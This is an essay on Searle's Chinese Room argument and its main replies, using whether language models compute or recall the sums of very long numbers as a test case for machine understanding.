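# The Chinese Room argument and large-number arithmetic as a test of understanding in language models

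## The question, and how long arithmetic is done

The Chinese Room argument is a thought experiment about whether a computer could understand language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching characters to other characters by shape alone. He gets so good at following them that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* counts it among the best-known arguments in recent philosophy.

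A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text, including many sums with their answers. When a model gives 12 for 7 + 5, the answer doesn't show whether it worked out the sum or reproduced something from its training. But almost certainly nobody has ever written down the sum of two random forty-digit numbers, and no store could hold the answers to all sums of that length, so it seems that a model that gets them right must be working them out. Failure would then suggest that its right answers on short sums came from memory, though both inferences can be disputed.

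Whether a system understands is a separate question from whether it retrieves stored answers or computes them from smaller pieces. Searle accepted that machines calculate. He wrote that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. A person can also understand an answer without computing it. An adult who says that seven eights are fifty-six has almost certainly recalled it, and nobody takes this as a sign that she doesn't understand it.

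Ten years later, in Scientific American (1990), Searle described the Turing test as the view that a computer has a human cognitive ability if an expert cannot tell its performance from that of a person who has the ability. His two examples were doing addition and understanding Chinese. He had already granted that an adding machine calculates, but he never granted that a machine understands Chinese because of its program. So anyone who argues from sums to understanding has to explain what the sums are evidence of beyond calculation.

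### How a language model handles a sum

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it works with tokens, which are chunks of text that the model reads or writes as single units. A token is often a whole English word, sometimes a piece of one, and in numbers a digit or a small group of digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study of addition from Google, reports that the software that prepares text for OpenAI's GPT-5 splits digits into threes from the left, leaving any remaining one or two at the end, while Google's Gemma 3 takes every digit separately. GPT-5 therefore receives 4997, typed without a comma, as 499 and 7, which is not how a person would split it for addition.

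The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which goes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many small units that multiply their inputs by weights and pass on the results. The model learns these weights during training. Developers run it over vast amounts of text, have it predict each next token, and adjust the weights to make the right token more likely. Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion of them and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. In ordinary training, nobody programs in a rule for carrying or a table of sums. If a model has either, it is stored in the weights in a form that nobody chose and that researchers have to work out afterwards.

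In a single pass, the text runs through all the model's layers once, producing a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs another pass, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each pass uses the same number of layers for 2 + 2 as for a sum of two forty-digit numbers. A model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate working before it answers, which researchers call chain of thought. Later passes take in these steps as part of the text. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to produce such steps by default.

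Many models can also use tools, which are other programs such as calculators, by writing a command and reading the result. One system that Bie and colleagues tested was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) that could run code. It usually added the numbers with a short program written in Python, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the output. Because the Python program does the adding, testing whether the model itself can add requires taking the tool away, though few people would ban written steps as well. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed similar rules in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), where he replaced Searle's room with a Summation Room whose occupant has to add twenty ten-digit numbers. He would rule out calculators and phone calls to a friend but allow any amount of pencil and paper.

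### Two sums on paper

The schoolbook method of addition puts one number under the other, lines up the units, and goes from right to left a column at a time. When a column comes to more than 9, its last digit goes into the answer and the 1 moves to the next column on the left. That 1 is the carry. (With more than two numbers in the list, the carry can be larger.) Here is 4,997 + 2,006:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
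|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| First number | 4 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Second number | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Column total | 7 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Digit of the answer | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

To add 4,997 and 2,006, we start with the units, which come to 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. The tens are 9 and 0, and the carried 1 brings them to 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The same happens in the hundreds. The thousands come to 7, and the answer is 7,003. If we change 2,006 to 2,002, the units come to 9, nothing carries, and the answer is 6,999. Changing the last digit of one number has changed every digit of the answer.

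This is easy for a person, who starts from the right. A language model normally writes its answer from the left, so unless it has written out some steps first, it has to compute the effect of the whole chain of carries before it writes the 7.

Long multiplication uses the same carrying but has more to keep track of. For 47 × 36, you start with the 6. Six sevens are 42, so you write 2 and carry 4; six fours are 24, and the carried 4 makes 28. That gives 282. Next you multiply by the 3. Three sevens are 21, so you write 1 and carry 2; three fours are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14. That gives 141, but the 3 stands for 30, so you move 141 one place to the left to get 1,410. The two results, 282 and 1,410, are called partial products, and adding them in columns gives 1,692.

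"Partial product" can also mean the product of two single digits. This example has four of these (42, 24, 21 and 12), and their number grows with the square of the number of digits in each factor. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers this way takes 400 of them, while adding the same numbers takes twenty columns.

People doing such a sum recall 7 + 6 rather than work it out. The Department for Education's *Mathematics guidance* (2020) for primary schools in England recommends "automatic recall" of a core set of addition and multiplication facts, partly so that pupils can give more attention to new ideas. It also recommends teaching written methods, including column addition of numbers with up to three digits in year 3 and multiplication of a number with up to four digits by a single digit in year 5. Children need these methods to solve even two-digit problems whose answers they haven't memorised,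 and they need the facts to carry out each step.

In computing, a lookup table stores the finished answer to each question separately, while a procedure works out an answer from the parts of the question in a finite set of steps. Arithmetic on paper is a procedure that uses a small lookup table. Levesque writes out one such method for the occupant of his Summation Room, who knows no arithmetic. A ten-by-ten table gives the total of any two single digits, from 00 to 18, and a few instructions tell the occupant which digits to look up next and where to write the results. With slight changes, the same table and instructions would work for numbers of any length.

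The mix of table and rule can vary. Levesque points out that someone with a better memory could learn a hundred-by-hundred table and take the columns two at a time, while binary, which has only the digits 0 and 1, needs only a two-by-two table. He counts all of these as adding. His extreme case is a book with a separate entry for every possible list of twenty numbers. Such a book could not physically exist, and in his view someone who memorised all of it would still only be looking up sums.

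There is no sharp line between retrieving an answer and computing it. Someone who remembers that 47 + 36 is 83 has retrieved the answer, while someone who remembers 7 + 6 and 4 + 3 and combines them with the carry has computed it from sums they remember. For a model that reads digits in groups of three, a table of the sums of every two groups would have a million entries. That is too many for a schoolchild to memorize, but not obviously too many for a network with billions of weights. A right answer on numbers that short therefore doesn't show whether the model used anything more than a table.

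### What "understanding arithmetic" can mean

People who say that a pupil or a machine understands arithmetic sometimes mean only that the answers are correct. This is the easiest sense to measure. Bie and colleagues gave each model 100 random additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit matched. A pocket calculator understands arithmetic in this sense, at least for numbers that fit on its display, and so does a printed table of sums, for the sums it lists.

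A more demanding use of the phrase requires a general method that works on numbers of any length. Right answers within a limited range do not guarantee that. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes experiments on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, after extra training on arithmetic. Its accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in its training. The paper concludes that a limited set of examples can give a model some of the local structure of addition without a rule that works for longer numbers. It also notes that longer numbers test both whether the model can represent the numeral and whether it can apply the procedure to it, so a model could fail for either reason. Nor does a wrong answer show that the method is missing, since a pupil who knows how to add can still forget a carry.

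A person can also know what the numerals stand for, such as that "4" means four and that 13 is how many counters are on the table. Schools teach this alongside the written methods. The Department for Education has pupils lay out counters in frames of ten and place numbers along a line, though neither exercise is needed for carrying a 1. Levesque accepts that a person who memorises his pamphlet may have none of this knowledge. That person may never have heard of addition, and the procedure would still work if the digits were replaced with unfamiliar signs. Levesque holds that this person still knows how to add.

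Searle complained that computers lack this kind of knowledge. If you type "2 plus 2 equals?", he wrote, the machine will type "4", but it has no idea that the sign means 4, or that it means anything. He was not accusing it of getting the sum wrong or looking the answer up.

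## Searle's argument step by step

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples of such a story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it comes burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained "scripts", stored descriptions of what usually happens in places like restaurants.

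Searle had no objection to using such programs as tools for stating psychological theories precisely and testing them, which he called weak AI. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. If strong AI is true, Schank's computer understood the story about the hamburger, and its program also explains how people understand the story. Searle didn't attribute these views to Schank, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank as writing that one of his programs "understands stories". Searle meant his objection to cover any computer simulation of a mental ability, so the details of Schank's programs didn't matter to him.

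### Inside the room

Searle suggested testing a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked as the theory says, so he imagined himself in the computer's place. He is locked in a room and given three batches of Chinese writing. The second batch comes with rules in English for correlating it with the first, and the third comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story", the third "questions", what he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program".

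The same people also give Searle stories in English and ask him questions about them in English. Many retellings leave this part out, but it works like a control in an experiment. To people outside the room, his answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English and produces the Chinese by matching shapes. Understanding therefore can't consist in giving good answers.

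Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand the stories, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room, and he doesn't understand them. He was much less sure about whether the program explains human understanding. He saw no reason to believe it does, but he admitted that he hadn't shown the idea to be false and that people might run some program when they read English.

Some of Searle's critics had told him that understanding comes in degrees. He agreed, saying that he understands stories in English, less well in French, and even less well in German. But he understands no Chinese, and his argument needed only clear cases.

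The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several thinkers who imagined people inside thinking machines before Searle did. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) pictured a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor inside would find parts pushing on one another but nothing to explain a perception. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program written in ordinary language for a person to carry out. His example played chess, and the person following it didn't need to know the game.

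The closest forerunner is "The Game", a 1961 story that Anatoly Mickevich published under the name Dneprov. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The students could all do the arithmetic, but doing it gave them no hint that it involved Portuguese.

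### The premises

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what it calls the narrow argument in three lines, which come to this:

1. If strong AI is true, some program for conversing in Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to every system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The argument is valid. The first line is about every system that runs the program, so a single exception refutes it, and a person who carries out the program's steps counts as one of those systems. Nobody had such a program in 1980, but the argument only needs it to be possible. Most of the dispute is about the second line, which relies on Searle's judgement that he would understand nothing and on treating him as the whole system. Supporters of the systems reply say he is only part of it.

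The narrow argument doesn't explain why running a program falls short. Searle gave his explanation in *Can Computers Think?* (1984), a chapter of his book *Minds, Brains and Science*. It uses a distinction between syntax, which is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, which is what the symbols mean. In simplified form it goes:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
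3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. So no program is sufficient, by itself, for a mind.

Searle took the first premise to be true by definition. A program's steps refer only to the form of the symbols, which is why the same program can run on very different machines. He wrote that the zeros and ones in a computer are "just numerals; they don't even stand for numbers". For the second premise he appealed to everyday experience. If you are wishing for a cold beer, your thought is about beer. He then added the premise that brains cause minds, and concluded that brains can't do this solely by running a program. This extended the argument from claims about computers to the theory that human thinking is itself computation.

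The thought experiment supports the third premise. In his 1990 Scientific American article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle wrote that the room had demonstrated this premise. But in the same article he said that the premise is true by definition at one level, and in 1984 he had described the room as a reminder of something we knew all along. If the premise only means that the shape of a "4" differs from its meaning, it is hardly worth disputing, and enough symbol handling of the right kind might still produce meaning. If it means that no amount of symbol handling could produce meaning, it contradicts strong AI but needs evidence, and the evidence is that one man fails to understand the symbols he handles.

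Searle had another argument for the premise, which doesn't depend on what it is like to be the man in the room. Suppose the man decides to read the Chinese characters as chess moves, while someone looking in through the window reads them as stock market predictions. The man handles the characters exactly as before, so how he handles them can't determine what they are about.

Searle didn't show that a long conversation in Chinese could also be read as a chess game, and it would be very surprising if it could. It is easy to find a second reading that works for arithmetic. In "2 + 3 = 5", for example, each numeral can stand for a 1 followed by that many zeros, and "+" can stand for multiplication. The signs then mean that 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. Every correct addition of whole numbers becomes a correct multiplication in this way, and a machine that manipulates the signs would do the same thing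 under either reading. So the rules for adding don't settle what the numerals stand for, though they narrow it down a great deal, since most other readings would make the answers false.

### What Searle says about sums

Searle introduced the adding machine in his 1980 paper before discussing any of the replies. We say that it knows how to add and subtract but not divide, just as we say that an automatic door knows when to open. In Searle's view, we talk like this because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we attribute our own intentionality to them. He then said that a programmed computer understands what his car and his adding machine understand, "namely, exactly nothing".

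Searle mentions the adding machine's calculating capacities near the end of the paper, where he tries to explain why anyone believes in strong AI. He blames a remnant of behaviourism, the view in psychology that considers only inputs and outputs. If a computer gives the same answers as a person, people are tempted to credit it with the same mental states. The adding machine is his counterexample, because it can calculate as people do but has no thoughts about numbers. He meant the Chinese Room to show that a machine could also hold a conversation without understanding it.

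The example of the computer that types "4" comes from a passage on the phrase "information processing". Searle wrote that when a person thinks about an arithmetic problem, the information is about something, while the computer only turns some symbols into others. He added that the computer isn't just missing information about what its symbols stand for, because as far as it is concerned they don't stand for anything, and all it has is more symbols. If this is right, giving it a definition of four wouldn't help, and neither would having it explain correctly that four is the number after three.

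Searle returned to arithmetic in 1990. He wrote that many people suspect computers might be able to think about numbers but could never fall in love or have a sense of humour. AI researchers complained that these people were moving the goalposts, and Searle thought the complaint was fair. He held that simulating a thought about arithmetic is not thinking, just as printing "I love you, Suzy" is not love.

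Searle therefore never counted flawless arithmetic as evidence of understanding, however long the numbers. In *Can Computers Think?* he wrote that neither the speed of a computer's calculations nor the size of its program makes any difference. By his account, a machine that adds hundred-digit numbers can calculate more than the one on his desk but understands just as little. A language model that drops a carry in the thirtieth column does not confirm his argument, because he granted from the start that the machine's answers would be perfect.

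Searle said that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and adding machines don't, and that a theory that denies this is false. Most readers will probably agree, but he did not argue for the claim about adding machines, so he gave no reason to reject the view that a pocket calculator thinks very slightly.

### What the rule book may contain

Some tellings of the story make it easy to think that the rule book is a long list of questions with an answer beside each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle working with a "pad of paper and lookup table", and in 1984 Searle himself had the computer "match the question against its memory". On this reading, the man fails to understand because he only looks things up, and the argument would not apply to a system that worked out its answers.

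The argument in Searle's 1980 paper covers programs that work out their answers as well as programs that look them up. Schank's programs combined a story with a script to get an answer that the story didn't contain. In the version that Searle discusses under the systems reply, the man has a ledger of rules, data banks of symbols, and plenty of scratch paper and pencils "for doing calculations". Later he memorises everything and calculates in his head. In another version, the program simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle writes that he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. That includes a procedure for long multiplication as well as a list of stored answers.

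Suppose somebody passes in a note asking, in Chinese, for the sum of two forty-digit numbers. A list of answers would be no use, so the rule book would need something like the schoolbook method. The man would be computing the sum, but on Searle's account he still wouldn't know what the characters meant.

The man in the room might guess that the ten signs are digits, because he learned to add at school and the way they combine could start to look familiar. He could never work out which character means "hamburger" by shuffling symbols. But he would recognize addition only because he already understood it, and he wouldn't have learned it from the program.

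Because Searle had allowed for computation all along, proof that a language model computes its sums would leave his argument untouched.

### Brains and other machines

In a series of questions and answers at the end of his paper, Searle says that machines can obviously think, since we are machines ourselves. He thought a man-made machine could think if its nervous system were enough like ours, and perhaps even if it used a different chemistry. He also agreed that a digital computer could think, but for a trivial reason: he thought that people can be described as running any number of programs. He told Paul Almond (2009) in an interview that anybody who adds one and one to get two is a computer, so some computers think. He answered no only to the question of whether something could think solely because it ran the right program.

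In Searle's view, understanding also requires something with the causal powers of the brain. He held that brain processes produce understanding in roughly the way that other bodily processes produce milk or digest food, a position he later called biological naturalism. This explains why he stressed the difference between simulating a thing and duplicating it. A computer simulation of a storm, for example, doesn't make anyone wet. He wrote in 1984 that a diesel engine works differently from a petrol engine but must have at least the same power to drive a car as fast. In the same way, anything else that caused minds would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's.

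Searle used an artificial heart as his example in a 2014 essay for the New York Review of Books. New Savanna's blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes the essay at length. The artificial heart contains no muscle tissue but pumps blood, while a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. Searle said that we don't yet know how much of the brain's chemistry is essential, and that an artificial brain might be made of completely different materials.

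None of this tells an engineer which powers to copy. Searle admitted that his conclusion about causal powers follows trivially from the premise that brains cause minds. The comparison with storms is also less convincing for arithmetic. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a program that simulates an accountant adding up a column of figures produces a total as good as the accountant's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that a simulation is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on how a system is organised. Adding seems to meet that condition. Searle could accept this and still say that understanding is like the storm, but he would need to give a reason.

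Searle's conclusion is also weaker than his claim that a computer's understanding is zero. If running a program isn't sufficient for understanding, a particular computer might still understand for some other reason. Searle came close to saying this in 1990, when he wrote that his computers give off heat and make a humming noise, and that it was logically possible for them to give off consciousness as well. He considered the idea scientifically out of the question, but said that the Chinese Room wasn't supposed to refute it. His claim about computers therefore relied on his beliefs about biology as well as on the Chinese Room.

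### Does a calculator really calculate?

Searle later thought he had conceded too much in the Chinese Room argument by assuming that computers at least have a syntax. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that even syntax depends on somebody's interpretation. A computer's physical states are voltages, and people decide which voltage to treat as a 1 and which as a 0.

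A simple circuit shows what he meant. It has two inputs, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the circuit works out the carry when you add two binary digits, because only 1 + 1 carries. If low stands for 1, the same circuit, with its wiring unchanged, gives a 1 whenever at least one input is 1, which is the wrong carry when only one input is 1.

Searle presented this as a separate argument. He had meant the room to show that symbols have no meaning of their own, and he now argued that physical events are not symbols on their own either. His example was a computer that multiplies six by eight. It might convert the numbers to binary and then add repeatedly, in steps that consist of printing and erasing zeros and ones. He said his opponents admitted that nothing in the machine corresponds directly to the multiplication but insisted that the zeros and ones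 were really there. He thought the zeros and ones also depended on an observer's interpretation.

This changed what he said about calculators. In 1980 he wrote that an adding machine has calculating capacities. In the 2014 essay, as New Savanna quotes it, he called his own addition of 2 + 2 "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real" and said that a pocket calculator's addition depends on human interpretation. He had explained the difference in the 1990 lecture, where he said that a person doing long division on paper gets the right digits by consciously following rules, while a machine only behaves as if it were following them.

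Searle even said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program. Several philosophers, among them Chalmers and Ned Block, replied that walls are not computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they pointed out that a program also describes what a computer would have done in other circumstances. If you had typed 2 + 3 instead of 2 + 2, the calculator would have shown 5, and nothing like this is true of the wall. Searle had granted in his lecture that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude walls, but he didn't think it would remove the need for an interpreter. He seems to have been partly right, since the way the circuit works fits two readings. But it doesn't fit every reading, so what it computes doesn't depend only on the observer.

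Searle allowed that researchers could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched a particular program, but he denied that the pattern would count as computation without somebody to interpret it. So his view allows a factual answer to whether a language model computes its sums or retrieves them. A network that stored a separate answer for every sum would respond differently to a changed digit than one that passed carries from column to column, and researchers can look for that difference whatever they call it.

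## The main replies to Searle and his answers

Searle presented the Chinese Room argument at several universities before publishing it, and in his 1980 paper he answered half a dozen objections raised there. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the paper with 27 commentaries. By 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Pat Hayes was defining cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle. Most critics agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but they disagree with Searle about what follows from that or about whether a different machine would understand. Some distrust any judgement about such a strange case.

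### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply think that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room doesn't. The system includes the man, the rule book, the stores of Chinese characters and the paper he works on. The man is like a computer's central processor, which nobody expects to understand anything. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly argued that people, not their brains, understand English, although their brains make this possible. If the systems reply is right, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the system fails to understand it.

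Searle answered the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and the characters and do all the calculations in his head. The man can even leave the room and work outdoors. The system now contains nothing that isn't in him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. Levesque designed his Summation Room partly to attack this answer. Searle was embarrassed to give even this reply, because he couldn't see how anyone outside the grip of an ideology would believe that a man who knows no Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, understand it.

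Some supporters of the systems reply then said that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason he could see to credit the Chinese one with understanding was that it would pass the Turing test, and whether passing is enough was the question at issue. He also thought the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. His stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, so it would understand something too if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough.

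Searle's stomach example is weak because the room answers questions about hamburgers as well as a native speaker would, and nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as doing the same. His critics made a similar objection to his example of the wall.

The philosopher Jack Copeland makes a more modest but stronger objection in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*. He argues that the man's not understanding Chinese doesn't imply that the system doesn't understand it, and compares Searle's inference to concluding that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner hasn't. Copeland claims only that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion. He agrees that the systems reply assumes what it ought to prove, and he doesn't believe that Schank's program understood anything.

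Memorising the rules closes the gap only if we also assume that when a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Copeland offers a counterexample. AI researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's brain without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man sees the formulas on a screen, but they mean nothing to him. So a part of him can prove theorems that he can't. If Searle replies that the man can now prove theorems without knowing it, he can no longer treat the man's own denial as evidence, yet he relies on just such a denial from the man who has memorised the rule book.

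This refutes the general principle. It is less clear that it settles the case of understanding, since Searle always allowed that a machine can calculate. He could say that the patch of brain proves theorems the way his adding machine adds, without knowing what they are about. But he would then need to explain why the principle holds for understanding when it fails for proving theorems, and Copeland points out that Searle gave no argument for the principle.

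### A second mind in the same head

The philosopher John Haugeland objected to the memorisation answer on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Searle was imagining what it would be like to consciously carry out, step by step, the operations that make up somebody else's mind. There is no reason the person doing that work should share the resulting thoughts.

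This is close to the virtual mind reply, which Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested in 1980. On their view, running the program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the whole system. A rough analogy is a video game in which one character is clever and speaks Chinese, another is stupid and speaks only English, and neither description fits the console that runs them both.

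The philosopher David Cole argued that any mind that understood Chinese in the room would not be Searle's. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, but a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers wouldn't describe Searle's height or breakfast. Cole also imagined one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean, has different memories in each language, and denies in each that it knows the other. If there are two minds, they can't both be Searle's.

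Cole shows that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, but he doesn't show that anyone does. A novelist's characters also differ from the novelist, and they understand nothing. Cole does establish that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about such a mind, if there is one. In another of his thought experiments, each neuron in Cole's head is conscious and knows only about its own chemical activity. The neurons would wrongly find it incredible that their combined work produces someone who understands English.

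Four researchers debated this by email, and Hayes, Harnad and colleagues published the exchange in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (1992). The philosopher Tim Maudlin had suggested that two separate minds might exist in one physical system, and the computer scientist Donald Perlis applied this idea to the man who has memorised the rules. Perlis argued that Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which could in turn produce a second mind by following the rules, just as one layer of software runs on top of another. He claimed only that Searle had given no argument against this possibility, not that a second mind would arise.

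Stevan Harnad, a psychologist who had edited the journal that published Searle's paper, took Searle's side. He agreed that the Chinese Room is not a strict proof, but argued that a thought experiment can show that a theory leads to something very hard to believe, which is a good reason to drop the theory. Perlis answered that what Harnad found hard to believe was simply what the theory claims, that there is understanding at a level the man is unaware of. He said that calling this implausible meant disbelieving the theory from the start.

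Harnad gave a better argument than an appeal to plausibility. Normally we can't check whether another being has a mind, because we can't become that being. But if mental states depend only on the program, anything that runs the program must have the same mental states. A person could then run it and tell us whether he has them. Harnad called this "Searle's Periscope" in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001). Searle, running the program, reports that he finds no understanding of Chinese. Harnad thought that anyone who still claims there is a hidden mind is confusing a system we can interpret as having a mind with one that has a mind. In *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors* (1990), he had compared this to reading a message in tea leaves and, when asked for evidence, reading more from them.

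The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended Searle in a similar way. He imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and found it very implausible that a person carrying out the steps could give rise to a disembodied understanding that didn't affect that person's own consciousness.

Through the periscope, however, Searle can observe only his own mind. If running the program produced a second mind, he would report the same thing he reports now. Penrose and Harnad may be right that there is no such mind, and nobody has given much reason to believe in one apart from the quality of the answers. But in 1990 Searle called his refutation of strong AI "simple and decisive", and it isn't decisive if it leaves open the possibility of a second mind.

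In the 1992 exchange, Hayes denied that Searle was running the program at all. A computer doesn't read its instructions and decide to obey them. Each instruction puts it into a state that causes the next change, whereas Searle can always decide to stop. Hayes also imagined Searle absorbing the rules so thoroughly that they ran by themselves. He expected that Searle would then go into a kind of coma while something else took over his voice and hearing. Hayes wondered whether, if you asked this thing in Chinese what it had in its left trouser pocket, Searle's hand would go down and check without his knowing why.

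Harnad replied that if it matters who or what carries out the steps, the program alone doesn't make the mind, which is what Searle had said. The nap doesn't seem to help Hayes much either. If somebody unplugs a computer halfway through a program, nobody concludes that it wasn't running the program until then.

### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply accept that a program confined to a room can't know what its words mean. They propose putting the computer inside a robot that sees through a television camera and acts with arms and legs. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or because somebody explained it in terms of things we had seen or eaten. A robot could learn in the same way, and its symbols would then be about hamburgers because hamburgers were part of what caused them.

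Searle first answered that the robot reply gives up strong AI, since it adds causal links with the outside world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out move its arms, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to match with other symbols, and he still doesn't understand Chinese.

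His first answer is fair, given how he defined strong AI, but it also narrows his conclusion. If a program can't produce understanding by itself but can when it controls a robot, then some computers could understand, and the program would be a large part of the reason.

Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the theory that thinking is computation, attacked the second answer in 1980. He granted that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. But he argued that a little man in the robot's head, passing notes between the camera and the arms, is plainly the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. He admitted that nobody knew what the right ones were. In 1991 he went further and said, much as Hayes did, that in a machine that really runs a program, one symbol must cause the next directly,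 with no man in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms he had met.

The robot reply also raises the question of who is supposed to understand. Georges Rey, who combined it with the systems reply, pointed out that the isolated room isn't equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who can look around and act. If somebody asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might name an old friend who has just walked in. If somebody telephones Searle inside the robot and asks him the same question in English, he will say he sees only the walls of his room. And if the robot then destroys Tokyo, nobody would blame Searle, because he had no idea it was happening.

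This dispute reflects a more general disagreement about meaning. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's connections with the world. He imagined a brain in a vat, fed by a computer with signals from a world that doesn't exist. The brain might produce apparent English, but its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because it had never seen or handled one. Many philosophers came to share some version of this view. If it is right, a symbol inside the robot can be about hamburgers because of where it came from, whether or not the man who handles it knows this. Searle continued to treat meaning as subjective and tied to consciousness, so he thought the man's ignorance settled the question.

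Harnad's version is known as symbol grounding. He asked how symbols connected only to other symbols can mean anything to the system that uses them, rather than only to the people who interpret them. He proposed connecting some symbols to the system's own ability to use its senses to pick out and handle the things they refer to, and building the others from those. Harnad thinks the Chinese Room argument wouldn't apply to such a system. Turning light into signals is a physical process, which Searle can't carry out by following rules about squiggles, so he could never be the whole system. Supporters of this version would have to give up the idea that having a mind is only a matter of running a program, which Harnad was glad to do. In 2012 he argued that even a grounded robot might lack the feeling of understanding.

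Grounding is easier to picture for hamburgers than for numbers. For "4", it might mean being able to count out four blocks, which a pocket calculator can't do. But nobody has ever counted a forty-digit number of anything. People reach such numbers through more symbols, namely the notation and the rules for using it. So it would be unreasonable to demand that every numeral have its own link to the world. Harnad's proposal doesn't, since it allows a few grounded symbols to support the rest.

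### Copying the brain

Schank's programs worked with facts about restaurants. Supporters of the brain simulator reply imagine a program that instead copies the brain of a Chinese speaker, neuron by neuron, as she reads a story and answers questions about it. They argue that we can't say she understands and the computer doesn't, because the same firings happen in the same order in both.

Searle found this an odd suggestion from a believer in strong AI, because the idea had been that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the rule book with a huge system of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man's instructions now tell him which valves to open, and when he has opened the right ones, the answer comes out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese,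 and that the man could memorise the pipes if necessary. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pipes are a weaker case than the room. In the room, Searle could report that he didn't understand. Nobody can report what it is like to be the pipes, so we have to rely on the intuition that pipes don't think, much as Leibniz relied on our intuitions about his mill. Most people have that intuition, but they might have it about neurons too if they had never heard that brains think.

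The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this criticism in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which appeared in the same issue of Scientific American as Searle's article. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic of Maxwell's who stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should light up, but it stays dark. The critic concludes that forces alone can't be sufficient for light. The waves are there, but their frequency is about 10<sup>15</sup> times too low for the eye to detect.

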